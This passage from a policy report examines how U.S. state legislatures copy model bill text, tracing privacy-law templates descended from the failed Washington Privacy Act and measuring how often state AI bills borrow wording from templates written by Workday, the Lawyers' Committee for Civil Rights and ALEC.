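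Change over time also weakens the case for a uniform law. If every company's ideal shifts by a distance d while the uniform statute stays at ½, the average cost rises by τd². A shift of ½ would quadruple it, from τ/12 to τ/3. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999) argued along similar lines in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* that the costs of a uniform law probably outweigh the benefits for fast-changing transactions. The argument holds only if states are slower to amend a uniform law than one of their own.

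The case they were writing about resembles the worry about AI definitions. Article 2 of the Commercial Code covers sales of goods, and by the 1990s many people thought it fitted software licenses badly. The Commission and the American Law Institute spent about four years drafting a new Article 2B. Its critics included consumer groups, librarians, film studios and the Federal Trade Commission, and in April 1999 the two bodies gave up on adding it to the Code. The Commission issued the text that July as a separate act, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. Kobayashi and Ribstein doubted that many states would adopt it, and only Virginia and Maryland did.

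Meanwhile, courts kept applying the old law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a buyer ignored the license inside a software box and put the product's database online for a fee. A federal appeals court held that the license was enforceable under the existing Code. Judges can thus make an outdated statute workable for a while, although this is harder when the outdated part is a number.

### What the Commission has done on AI

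In September 2023, the Uniform Law Commission announced a study committee on state governments' use of AI, according to CDIA, a trade association for consumer-data companies. The committee was to consider rules for buying and auditing AI tools, disclosing what they can do, avoiding bias and letting people appeal. Its scope did not include private employers, lenders or AI developers. The Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* (April 2024), written for the committee, sorted state bills and laws into three clusters: government procurement, procedural safeguards and rules for specific contexts.

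The Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* still listed the committee in April 2026, more than two and a half years after its announcement. It also listed committees on neural data, on the protection of people's names and likenesses, and on children's online safety, all of which overlap with AI. The Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) describes two new drafting projects, on deed fraud and on who keeps the pets after a divorce, and five new study projects, none of which is on AI. As of August 2026 the Commission had no drafting committee on AI, and none of the four acts it approved in July dealt with the subject. Its closest finished texts are a 2019 act on self-driving cars and the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act.

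Legislators who wanted a definition of AI in these years therefore couldn't take one from a uniform act. By the broad counts, states enacted roughly 500 AI-related laws from 2024 to 2026, while the Commission was still deciding whether to draft anything. If it appointed a drafting committee early in 2027, the usual schedule would produce an act in 2028 or 2029. The Commission can start quickly, since the commissioners debated a deed-fraud draft only five months after the Executive Committee announced that project. But even with a quick start, they would be writing for states that already had their own definitions.

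### How ALEC works

Conservative activists founded ALEC in 1973 to bring companies and state legislators together. Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* describes ALEC in 2014, when it reported about 2,000 legislators as members. Most were Republicans, and each legislator paid $50 a year. Several hundred companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000 each and provided most of ALEC's funding.

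Legislators and company representatives sit on ALEC's task forces, each of which covers a policy area. A task force drafts and approves a model bill, which the board must also approve. ALEC distributes the text through its publications, meetings and website, and legislative members introduce it in their home legislatures. ALEC maintains that legislators have the final say over what it adopts, but The New York Times, quoted by Hertel-Fernandez, found from meeting minutes that corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators wanted. One of ALEC's policy directors said that companies, attorneys and other outside sources write most of the bills.

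ALEC gives its members research and other support along with model bills. In the early 1990s, it said it was answering 100 to 200 research requests a month from legislators, often within hours. It also supplies expert witnesses for hearings, and corporate members often pay for legislators to travel to its meetings. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas home from these meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

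### Which legislators use the templates

Hertel-Fernandez used a leaked internal scorecard to find out who relies on ALEC. It listed all 231 enactments of ALEC bills in 1995. Virginia had the most, with 21, and the median state had three. California's legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills, the second-highest number, but the state was near the bottom for enactments.

Hertel-Fernandez combined the scorecard with a survey of legislators from the same year. The statistical model predicts about 14 ALEC enactments in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy relative to campaigning and helping constituents, and about two in the state whose legislators spent the most. It predicts eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal.

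The same pattern appears among individuals. In the ten states with suitable records, 53% of legislators had written or sponsored at least one ALEC bill, as had about 36% of those who were not Republicans. ALEC templates accounted for an average of 15% of a legislator's bills, but the median was 3%, so a minority of legislators relied on them heavily. Legislators who led no committees were predicted to take 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more leadership posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35% and 10%. Hertel-Fernandez treats these posts as a measure of access to staff, because committees usually have staff even where individual members don't.

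The data cover one year and can't prove that lack of staff causes reliance on ALEC. Another study, by the political scientist Mary Kroeger, found that legislators with more experience and resources were *more* likely to introduce ALEC bills. The two studies agree about conservatism but not about resources. On resources, Hertel-Fernandez's results for whole states seem more reliable than the results for individual legislators, since Hansen and colleagues also found that legislatures with less staff and shorter sessions copied more.

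ALEC's bills don't seem to pass unusually often. ALEC claimed that 115 of its 826 bills introduced in 2009 were enacted, or about 14%, which is close to MultiState's average for all state bills in recent years. A template makes a bill easy to introduce, but the bill still has to get through committee.

### Templates in enacted laws

Garrett and Jansa compared laws with each other and with interest groups' templates. Their own summary, *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015), covers limits on insurance coverage for abortion and stand-your-ground laws. The anti-abortion group Americans United for Life had written a template for the first, and ALEC had one for the second. Garrett and Jansa linked each law to the text it most resembled. On both policies, the interest group's template was the most central text in the resulting network.

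Oklahoma's stand-your-ground law had a cosine similarity of 0.948 to ALEC's template, higher than the 0.88 that Hansen and colleagues found for Florida's law. The two studies may have prepared their texts differently, but Oklahoma's drafters probably worked from the template. ALEC issued it after Florida passed a similar law in 2005, so the wording may have begun in a legislature and reached other states through an interest group. Jansa and Garrett studied only two policies, both with well-promoted templates, so their results can't show how central templates are in general.

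In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that about 10,000 bills had been copied wholesale from model legislation over eight years, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation*. About 2,100 became law, or roughly five per state each year. This count leaves out bills that copied only a definition.

Progressive groups write templates too. Jansa and Garrett mention GLSEN, which campaigns for gay and lesbian students, and the State Innovation Exchange, which they call the liberal counter to ALEC. ALICE, founded in 2012 by the University of Wisconsin professor Joel Rogers, offered legislators a library of progressive bills. But Hertel-Fernandez found no group on the left that worked on ALEC's scale. ALICE had no legislators as members and no comparable budget for conferences and travel. Its staff did not see it as a direct counterweight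 to ALEC.

### Expertise, authorship and local fit

ALEC's defenders and critics largely agree that its templates are popular because many state legislators work part-time with little staff. Gene Whisnant, a part-time legislator in Oregon, called ALEC "a great resource". Outside the session, his staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week. Two environmental groups that opposed ALEC made much the same point in 2002, counting 41 states with part-time legislators, 33 of which gave them no paid staff. Without templates, some of these legislators would write worse bills or none at all.

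A legislator who needs outside help to write a bill may also need it to judge one. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired the progressive caucus in Virginia's legislature, said that even fellow progressives introduced ALEC bills because they had heard only one side. Definitions are especially hard to judge. A part-time legislator can probably tell whether a fine is too high, but may not know which software a two-line definition of an automated system covers.

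Hidden authorship makes this worse. A uniform act has a public drafting history and a name that usually shows where it came from, while a bill that a member has disguised, as Thompson did, has neither. ALEC also does not publish a list of its corporate members. If sponsors had to name their template, colleagues would at least know whose interests to consider, but this would not fix a clause that fits the state badly.

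Some evidence indicates that copied laws work less well. Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell examined state laws against bullying, laws against youth vaping and a model law on organ donation. They compared how much of each law was copied with outcomes such as survey results and donor registrations. Route Fifty reports that copying was associated with about a 12% reduction in success, though Jansa still thinks a copied policy is better than none. The study doesn't explain the gap, but Jansa suggests that negotiating a law brings in people who can foresee problems and who later want it to work. Another possibility is that states with poorly staffed legislatures, which copy more, also have less money to put any law into effect.

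### Who can amend a template later

The Uniform Law Commission can revise a uniform act through the same committees, readings and votes that produced it, but each state's law stays the same until its legislature passes the revision. Sometimes nearly every state passes it. The Commission reports that nearly all have enacted recent amendments to the parts of the Commercial Code on secured loans and wire transfers. Every state adopted the 1968 act on child custody disputes, and all but one have enacted the replacement that the Commission approved in 1997.

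The template itself often goes unrevised for decades. In July 2025, the Commission authorized a redraft of the Trade Secrets Act, forty years after the last amendment, and acknowledged "numerous changes in the law, practices, and technology" in between. It revised the Transfers to Minors Act after 43 years. The legislatures that enacted the old version must now decide whether to enact the new one.

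The revised Articles 2 and 2A of the Commercial Code, on sales and leases, are the best evidence here for lock-in. The old Article 2 was already in force almost everywhere, and no state enacted the revisions, though the Commission had spent years on them. Industry opposition may be enough to explain this, but the first state to adopt the revisions would also have had a different sales law from all the others.

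Withdrawing a template doesn't repeal the provisions that states have already copied from it. The Uniform Law Commission withdrew the Marketable Title Act as obsolete in 2015, but the American Land Title Association noted in 2022 that about 20 states had marketable title statutes and that some of these included the act's provisions.

ALEC can revise a template much faster, since it needs only a task force and its board. But updating an enacted copy still requires someone to introduce another bill, and if the original sponsor hid the source, the legislature may not know that a newer version exists. Money for revisions is also scarce. Kobayashi and Ribstein point out in *Law as a Byproduct* that private drafters generally lose their copyright in a text once a state enacts it, so they can't earn much by keeping it current. The Commercial Code is an exception, because licensing income from its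 copyrighted materials has built up an endowment that helps pay for revisions.

Definitions of AI have no such endowment. A state that copied its definition from a neighbor's statute has no drafting body to send it a correction, so its own legislators have to notice the problem or see that the neighbor has changed its law.

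## State privacy laws as a precedent

States began passing general privacy laws several years before they turned to AI, and nearly all of them used the same template. These laws give people rights over the data companies hold about them, such as the right to see it, correct it or have it deleted. CCIA (2026) counts 23 states with a comprehensive law of this kind. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, counts 24 because it includes Florida, where most of the rules apply only to companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Some of the template's definitions have been in force long enough to show what happens to borrowed wording after enactment.

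### How a failed bill became the template

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, but no other state used it as its main model. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) suggests that the law changed too often to copy. It began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill. Voters rewrote the law in 2020, and regulators have kept adding to it.

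Most states instead copied the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never passed. Legislators introduced it in 2019 and again in later years, but they disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue companies for violations, which was largely why it failed. The bill took many of its terms from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, but left out central parts, such as the rule that a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Its sponsors strengthened the text with each attempt. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* on the bill notes that Virginia enacted a law on the same framework in March 2021, while the latest version was pending.

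| Year | States that enacted a comprehensive privacy law | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 |
| 2021 | Virginia, Colorado | 3 |
| 2022 | Utah, Connecticut | 5 |
| 2023 | Iowa, Indiana, Montana, Tennessee, Texas, Oregon, Delaware | 12 |
| 2024 | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Kentucky, Nebraska, Maryland, Minnesota, Rhode Island | 19 |
| 2025 | None | 19 |
| 2026 | Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana, Vermont | 23 |

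Francis traces 18 of the first 19 laws, all except California's, to the Washington bill, though Washington itself still has no such law. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the four newest laws as largely Virginia-style. Virginia's law is one of the 18, so counting these four brings the total derived from the Washington bill to 22 of 23.

The later states probably started from Virginia's text or one of its descendants. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5062* (2021), the last version to fail before Virginia's law spread, counted location data as sensitive if it placed a person within a radius of 1,850 feet. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* uses 1,750 feet, and Francis lists 14 later states with the same figure, which they are unlikely to have chosen independently.

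States also copied thresholds that fitted them less well. The Washington bill covered companies that handled the data of 100,000 residents, or of 25,000 if the company made over a quarter of its revenue from selling data. Ten of the 18 laws in Francis's survey started with the same pair of resident counts, although the states' populations differ greatly. 100,000 people are about 1.1% of the population in Virginia but 3.1% in Iowa, so a company can reach a much larger share of Iowans before the law applies. Delaware chose 35,000, or 3.3% of its residents. Maryland used the same number, which is less than 0.6% of its residents because it has six times as many people. Maryland may have wanted a stricter law, but the repeated round numbers suggest that many drafters did not adjust them for population.

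### What industry contributed

Senator Dave Marsden, the chief sponsor of Virginia's bill, said that an Amazon lobbyist drafted it, according to *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The Register (2022) also attributes the first version to an Amazon lobbyist. This is compatible with the bill's descent from Washington's, since the lobbyist could have started from the Washington bill.

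Virginia's law differs from the 2021 Washington bill in some ways that favor companies. Under the Washington bill, a company "sells" data if it exchanges it for money or "other valuable consideration", such as a service. Virginia's definition covers only exchanges for money. Colorado and Connecticut later adopted the broader definition. The lobbyist may have worked from an earlier Washington draft, so these differences don't prove that Amazon narrowed the text.

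The template spread quickly with industry's help. In April 2021, a month after Virginia enacted its law, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* reviewed bills, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states and identified 14 with bills built on Virginia's industry-backed framework or on weaker models. In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney said the drafting office "took the Virginia language and applied Connecticut terminology" to produce one such bill, according to The Next Web's reprint of the investigation, *Big tech is pushing states to pass privacy laws*.

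Lobbyists can help with the text of a bill itself. In Utah, a lobbyist from an industry group, the State Privacy and Security Coalition, helped the sponsor present a replacement text at a hearing. Five large technology companies had 23 registered lobbyists in the state during the 2021 and 2022 sessions, 13 of whom had never registered there before, according to The Next Web (2022). Issue One (2023), which published seven case studies of such campaigns, argues that lobbyists overwhelmed the small, part-time legislatures of Utah and Alaska. That fits the evidence that legislatures with less staff copy more.

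EPIC calls the laws of 17 states "industry-drafted". The label fits Virginia, but is less accurate for states that adopted the framework and made it stricter. Issue One reports that industry opposition weakened Connecticut's bill, while Francis counts Connecticut among the states that strengthened the template. They can both be right, because a bill can lose provisions before it passes and still be stricter than Virginia's. Industry helped decide which text legislators started from, and it had the most influence in states that made few changes to that text.

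### Why the uniform act failed to spread

The Uniform Law Commission started drafting its own model privacy law in 2019 and approved it as the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in July 2021 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law*). The vote was 52 to 1 (IAPP, *Skepticism clouds ULC's pitch for uniform state privacy legislation*), but bills based on the act were introduced only in Nebraska, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia (JD Supra, *Understanding the ULC's Model Privacy*). More than a year after approval, the number was still three (Georgetown Law Technology Review, *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act*). Nebraska and Oklahoma later enacted privacy laws, but both chose the Washington framework.

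Timing was part of the problem, because the uniform act was ready for introduction in January 2022, after Virginia and Colorado had enacted laws with a shared structure that the act did not follow. It would have given companies another set of rules to learn. Schroeder (2022), in *The Uniform Law Commission's “Privacy Bill” Fails to Protect Privacy*, objected that the act would deepen the split among the states because it did not match the laws of California and Colorado.

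The act also relied on an unusual mechanism in which companies, consumers and others affected in an industry could agree on "voluntary consensus standards" for handling data. According to the D.C. Council's *B24-0451* (2021), the attorneys general of the states that had enacted the act would then have to adopt those standards. The first state to enact it would have had no other states to work with in this process, and its companies would have gained little uniformity.

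The act also had no obvious constituency. Schroeder, who works for EPIC, thought it did very little to protect privacy, and the Georgetown article criticizes it for putting business interests first. Companies that wanted light rules already had Virginia's law to promote. An earlier release might have helped the act, but it would still have needed supporters who preferred it to the alternatives.

### "Profiling" from Brussels to Virginia

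Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, interests or movements.

The Washington bill kept most of this definition, including the order of the examples, but left out "performance at work". It turned Article 22 into a right to opt out, so a company could profile people until they objected. It also dropped the word "solely", so consumers could opt out of profiling "in furtherance of" an important decision even if a person made it. Article 22 does not list the decisions it covers, but the bill named eight areas: financial services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment,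 health care and basic necessities such as food and water.

Virginia's definition of profiling matches the one in the 2021 Washington bill word for word, except that Virginia has "performed on personal data" where Washington had "of personal data", and "related to" where Washington had "concerning". With the simple alignment scoring used in the earlier example, the two definitions score 89. An exact copy of Washington's 35 words would score 105.

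Virginia's definition of the important decisions differs more in substance, because it covers only decisions made by the "controller", the company that determines why and how to process the data. Suppose a data company predicts which students will drop out and sells the predictions to colleges, which use them in admissions. On a literal reading, students could opt out of the data company's profiling under the Washington bill but not under Virginia's law, because the colleges make the decisions.

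| Text | Decisions covered | Must they be solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes |
| Washington bill, 2021 | Eight listed areas | No |
| Virginia, 2021 | The same areas, if the controller makes the decision | No |
| Colorado, 2021 | Nearly the same areas, but with "essential goods or services" in place of basic necessities | No, though later regulations distinguish levels of human involvement |
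| Connecticut, 2022 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes |
| Connecticut, as amended in 2025 | Those with "any legal or similarly significant effect" | No |
| Delaware, from January 2027 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | No, for the new duty to assess profiling |

Connecticut thus put back the restriction that Washington had removed. If a large landlord's software ranks apartment applicants and a clerk glances at the ranking before approving the top names, applicants could opt out of the ranking under Virginia's wording. Under Connecticut's 2022 wording, they could do so only if the clerk's glance was too slight to count as human involvement. Francis calls it debatable how much involvement is enough and notes that the uncertainty may affect whether companies add a person to the process. A company might add one mainly to avoid the opt-out.

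The template also contains an inconsistency that many states copied. Its list of important decisions includes "employment opportunities", but its definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. The Washington bill separately exempted data about job applicants when companies used it only for that purpose. Francis writes that, outside California, it is unclear how far the profiling rights apply to employment. They might cover an employer that used someone's shopping history to make a hiring decision, but probably not one that scored the person's application. Virginia's code still contains both definitions. Legislators may have accepted the ambiguity as a compromise, but such a conflict is also easy to miss when a state copies a whole set of definitions.

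### Revisions, and copies of revisions

Colorado addressed human involvement through regulations, without changing its statute. Its 2023 rules distinguish "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing and attach different protections to each. A state agency could refine the borrowed phrase this way only because Colorado's legislature had given it broad power to make rules. According to Francis, few states with Washington-style laws have given an agency such power.

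Connecticut amended the statute itself in 2025, replacing "solely automated" decisions with "any automated decision". The amendment, which took effect on July 1, 2026, also required companies to assess the impact of profiling used for important decisions. Delaware later added a requirement for an impact assessment of profiling in furtherance of automated decisions, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The resemblance suggests that Delaware borrowed from Connecticut, but both states could have used another source.

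Connecticut's amendment also drew on Minnesota's 2024 law, the first in the family to let people contest the result of profiling. In Minnesota, people can ask why the profiling led to the decision and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different one. If the decision rested on inaccurate data, they can have the company correct the data and reconsider. Connecticut's version is narrower. It omits the right to learn what would have changed the outcome and limits reconsideration to housing decisions.

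The clearest chain of copied amendments concerns children. In 2023 Connecticut required online services to use reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to minors. Colorado added similar protections in 2024 and Montana in 2025, while Virginia passed a more modest version in 2024. Connecticut went further in 2025 and banned several uses of minors' data outright, including targeted advertising.

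States have also revised their numerical thresholds. In 2025 Connecticut lowered its main threshold from 100,000 residents to 35,000, and Montana lowered its threshold from 50,000 to 25,000. Delaware's will fall from 35,000 to 10,000 in January 2027. Neither industry resistance nor the convenience of a shared number prevented these changes, which bring more companies under the laws.

According to Francis's list, nine of the 18 states with Washington-style laws had amended them by the end of 2025. CCIA reports that Delaware and Maryland did so in 2026, bringing the total to 11. Kentucky passed its first amendment before its law took effect. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that copying a law makes it nearly impossible to change, although many of the amendments were small or dealt with subjects other than profiling.

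The original definitions have nevertheless lasted. Virginia's legislature amended the section that contains them in 2022, 2024 and 2025, and in August 2026 the definition of profiling still differed from Washington's only in those few words. Given those three amendments, the difficulty of passing a bill does little to explain why the definition survived. Legislators may have been satisfied with it, or nobody may have pressed them to change it. "Any form of automated processing" is broad enough to cover both a simple credit score and a modern AI model, so its survival is weak evidence about what would happen to a definition that named a particular technique and then became outdated.

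Newer adopters did not always use the improved text. EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) criticized the new legislation for mirroring laws such as Virginia's, which was then five years old. All four of the 2026 laws include an opt-out for profiling with legal or similarly significant effects, but Alabama left out the duty to assess risky uses of data. Vermont added a requirement that companies disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Even after a state improves its own law, sponsors elsewhere can still copy the older version.

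### From privacy to AI

Maroney, who played a large role in writing Connecticut's privacy law, also started the main network of state legislators working on AI. He described plans for it in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers joined the first cohort, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The network, called the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, had over 200 members from more than 45 states by October 2024, according to its convener, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024).

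The group gave legislators a place to compare ideas before their sessions began. Members wrote in IAPP's open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* that they planned to release draft model bills by early January 2025 and collect comments. The signatories included Maroney, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California. They added that when some members wrote a model, the others did not necessarily endorse it. The group could therefore circulate text much faster than the Uniform Law Commission, but its drafts did not have to pass the commission's line-by-line readings or a vote of state delegations.

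The Future of Privacy Forum had stopped coordinating the group by February 25, 2025. That April, Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the U.S. Senate's commerce committee, said he was investigating whether the Forum had used federal grant money to promote AI laws in line with the Biden administration's agenda. Maroney told Privacy Daily (*Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*, 2025) that the group was "on pause" and that the Forum had provided only administrative support. The Forum wrote in its report on the AI bills of 2023 and 2024 that it had also engaged directly with policymakers on numerous proposals. This goes beyond administrative support, but it doesn't show that the Forum wrote the bills. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that a Princeton University technology-policy center later took over convening the group.

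AI bills also took wording from the privacy laws. Francis notes that bills on AI systems used for consequential decisions adopted the phrase "legal or similarly significant effects". One of them was *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)*, which the governor vetoed in 2025. Its sponsors had changed the phrase by adding "material" before "legal".

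## How much AI bill text is copied

Nearly all state privacy laws descend from one bill, but Miller (2024), in *More AI legislative proposals coming from US states*, reported that no uniform model for AI legislation had emerged as legislators prepared for their 2025 sessions, and that they would probably take pieces of Colorado's new law without copying it verbatim. Several organizations had written AI templates by then, however, and researchers have since measured how many bills share their wording. Those measurements most directly test the first two premises, that legislators copy AI bill text and that definitions are copied along with it.

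### Three AI templates

Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees, wrote a template on "automated decision tools" and shared it privately with legislators. According to The Record's 2024 investigation *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, the template calls for impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves, but not for independent audits, and it gives people no right to sue. It covers only tools that a company developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision.

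The *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, is a much stricter text written mainly for Congress. It would prohibit companies from using algorithms in ways that discriminate, and it would let people sue. Before releasing a product, a company would have to check whether harm was plausible and, if so, hire an independent auditor, according to the group's 2023 summary. The central term is "covered algorithm", a process that uses machine learning or techniques "of similar or greater complexity". The process need only help a person decide about someone's job, home, loan or another listed matter. A fixed scoring table also counts if a company derived it from such a process.

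In the invented hiring example, a hospital's software ranked applicants and a recruiter read the whole ranking before calling anyone. If the software uses machine learning, the Lawyers' Committee text covers it because it helps the recruiter decide. Under Workday's wording, the hospital could argue that the law doesn't apply because the recruiter controls the decision.

ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, finalized in August 2024, puts no such duties on companies. It creates a state AI office, an inventory of the AI that state agencies use, and a "learning laboratory" whose participants can get temporary relief from regulations. The act expires after a year unless the legislature renews it. It defines eight terms, but "artificial intelligence" isn't one of them. According to its findings, AI has "no consensus definition". Leaving AI undefined avoids a definition that could become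 outdated, but each agency has to decide for itself what belongs in the inventory. ALEC does define AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, where the definition covers machine-based systems that produce output in a way that "simulates human activity".

### Matches in 1,804 bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared these three templates with 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers work at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU has criticized the Workday text and endorsed a federal bill based on the Lawyers' Committee's text. The researchers' test is mechanical, though, and treats all three templates alike.

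Pham and colleagues split each text into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. They counted a template sentence as present in a bill if the bill had wording at least 80% similar to it, based on the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences passed this test.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where the similar bills were introduced |
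|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), New York (2), Massachusetts (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Washington, Oklahoma, Rhode Island (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah (1 each) |

The 25 matches amount to 1.4% of the sample, or slightly less if any bill matched two templates. The state legislatures alone had 20 matches among 1,564 bills, or 1.3%.

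These percentages are low partly because the sample is so broad. About 30% of the bills concern task forces, and their drafters have little reason to borrow from a template on hiring software. Similarly, Langehennig and Roney (2026) found that one in four of 3,124 state AI bills were purely procedural. A fairer comparison for the Workday and Lawyers' Committee templates is the 319 bills that Pham and colleagues classify as consumer protection and system regulation. If all 21 matches with those two templates fell into this group, they would make up 6.6% of it.

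The study also tested only three templates. The Cicero Institute's *Model State AI Innovation and Child Protection Act* (2025), for example, has its own definition of an AI system. These counts would not include bills that copied it, Colorado's law, or each other. The sample also ends before the states passed their frontier-model laws and the chatbot laws of 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's frontier law as the third in "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". Copying may therefore have become more common since April 2025.

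### Copying below the threshold

A definition is often a single sentence, so the ten-sentence minimum excludes bills in which only one definition was copied. Even a bill with nine one-sentence definitions taken word for word from a template would not count as similar to it if nothing else matched.

Connecticut's SB 2 may be a real case of copying that the threshold misses. The Record found that key language in the bill matched Workday's template almost word for word. The bill's sponsor, James Maroney, said he had considered the company's ideas after executives sent him the text. Yet the bill falls below the threshold in Pham and colleagues' analysis. The analysis used the latest version of each bill, and Maroney may have removed some of the borrowed wording by then. But the threshold would exclude any version that shared only a few sentences with the template, however important those sentences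 were.

The Lawyers' Committee template has an exception that lets companies use an algorithm solely for "self-testing" to find and prevent discrimination, or to widen a pool of applicants, participants or customers. A 2025 New Mexico bill has almost the same exception, including the phrase "to increase diversity or redress" past discrimination. A Rhode Island bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), introduces its exception in nearly the same words as New Mexico's. Pham and colleagues found no bill in either state that was highly similar to this template.

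The two state bills also put the exception in a different place. In the template, it limits the ban on discrimination, but the bills make it part of the definition of "algorithmic discrimination", so it applies to every duty that depends on that term. Both bills use Colorado's term, "high-risk" AI systems, instead of the template's "covered algorithm", so their drafters may have found the exception in Colorado's law or a related bill and never seen the template.

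### Which text came first

Four of the bills that match the Lawyers' Committee text date from 2023, but the group didn't release it until that December. Some sponsors may have seen drafts, but some of the template's wording probably also came from earlier bills. The template's definition of "personal data" closely resembles the definition of "covered data" in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a federal privacy bill. Some of the matches in Congress could therefore be copies of standard privacy language rather than of AI provisions.

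The origin of the Workday wording is just as unclear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331* summarizes a 2023 California bill that covered tools designed to "make, or be a controlling factor in making, consequential decisions". Workday's wording is very close, but it says "the controlling factor", which is narrower. A software score that an employer weighs equally with an interview could be "a controlling factor" but hardly "the controlling factor". Pham and colleagues can't tell whether bills like this one shaped Workday's template or whether the company had already shared its text with legislators.

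Workday did help with the bill's 2024 successor, AB 2930. According to The Record, a Workday lobbyist said in the sponsoring legislator's press release that the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2930* (2024), calls the bill "author-sponsored", which in California means that no outside group was its official sponsor. Readers who relied on that label would not have learned of Workday's part.

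ALEC's template probably came after the Utah bill that Pham and colleagues found to be similar, and that bill may be its source. The Utah Legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a Learning Laboratory in its 2024 session, months before ALEC finalized a template with the same two institutions.

### The Workday text after publication

The Record found bills resembling Workday's template in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. If that is right, sponsors there may have taken the wording from other legislators. Clyde Shavers, who sponsored Washington's bill, said he had worked with Workday and other companies and had also talked to a California legislator with a similar bill.

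Most of the criticism concerned the "controlling factor" wording. Without an independent audit, a company could declare that its software didn't control the decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those where an informed person uses the software but remains accountable. That distinction is reasonable, but the text let companies decide for themselves which kind of decision they were making.

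After The Record published the investigation in March 2024, the number of bills similar to Workday's text fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that the coverage and the campaign against the template may partly explain the drop. The shorter period in 2025 is unlikely to explain all of it, because matches with the Lawyers' Committee text rose from three to five between the same two periods. But the numbers are so small that two or three sponsors could have produced either change. Colorado's law, enacted in May 2024, also gave sponsors another text to start from. Opponents still refer readers to the investigation, which is linked in CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a union's guide to such bills.

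Miller reported in October 2024 that Colorado still had the only comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, so the Workday-style bills in the other states had apparently not become law by then. Their wording could still influence later bills, but those states would not have to repeal it to adopt a different definition.

### Copying between states and within them

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It reports that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Eunji Emily Kim's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, uses a sample of the same size from the same period, so the two probably describe the same research.

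Kim found that legislators reintroduced their own state's bills in later sessions and filed near-duplicates within a single session. Bills in different states also used similar rhetoric. The least common pattern was text moving from one state to another between sessions. Kim concludes that similar wording often reflects legislative routine or a wish to signal concern about AI rather than direct diffusion.

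Reusing bill text within a state can keep an old definition in use, though it can't spread that definition across the country. A sponsor who wrote a definition in 2023 and refiles the bill in 2025 may have no reason to look at that clause again.

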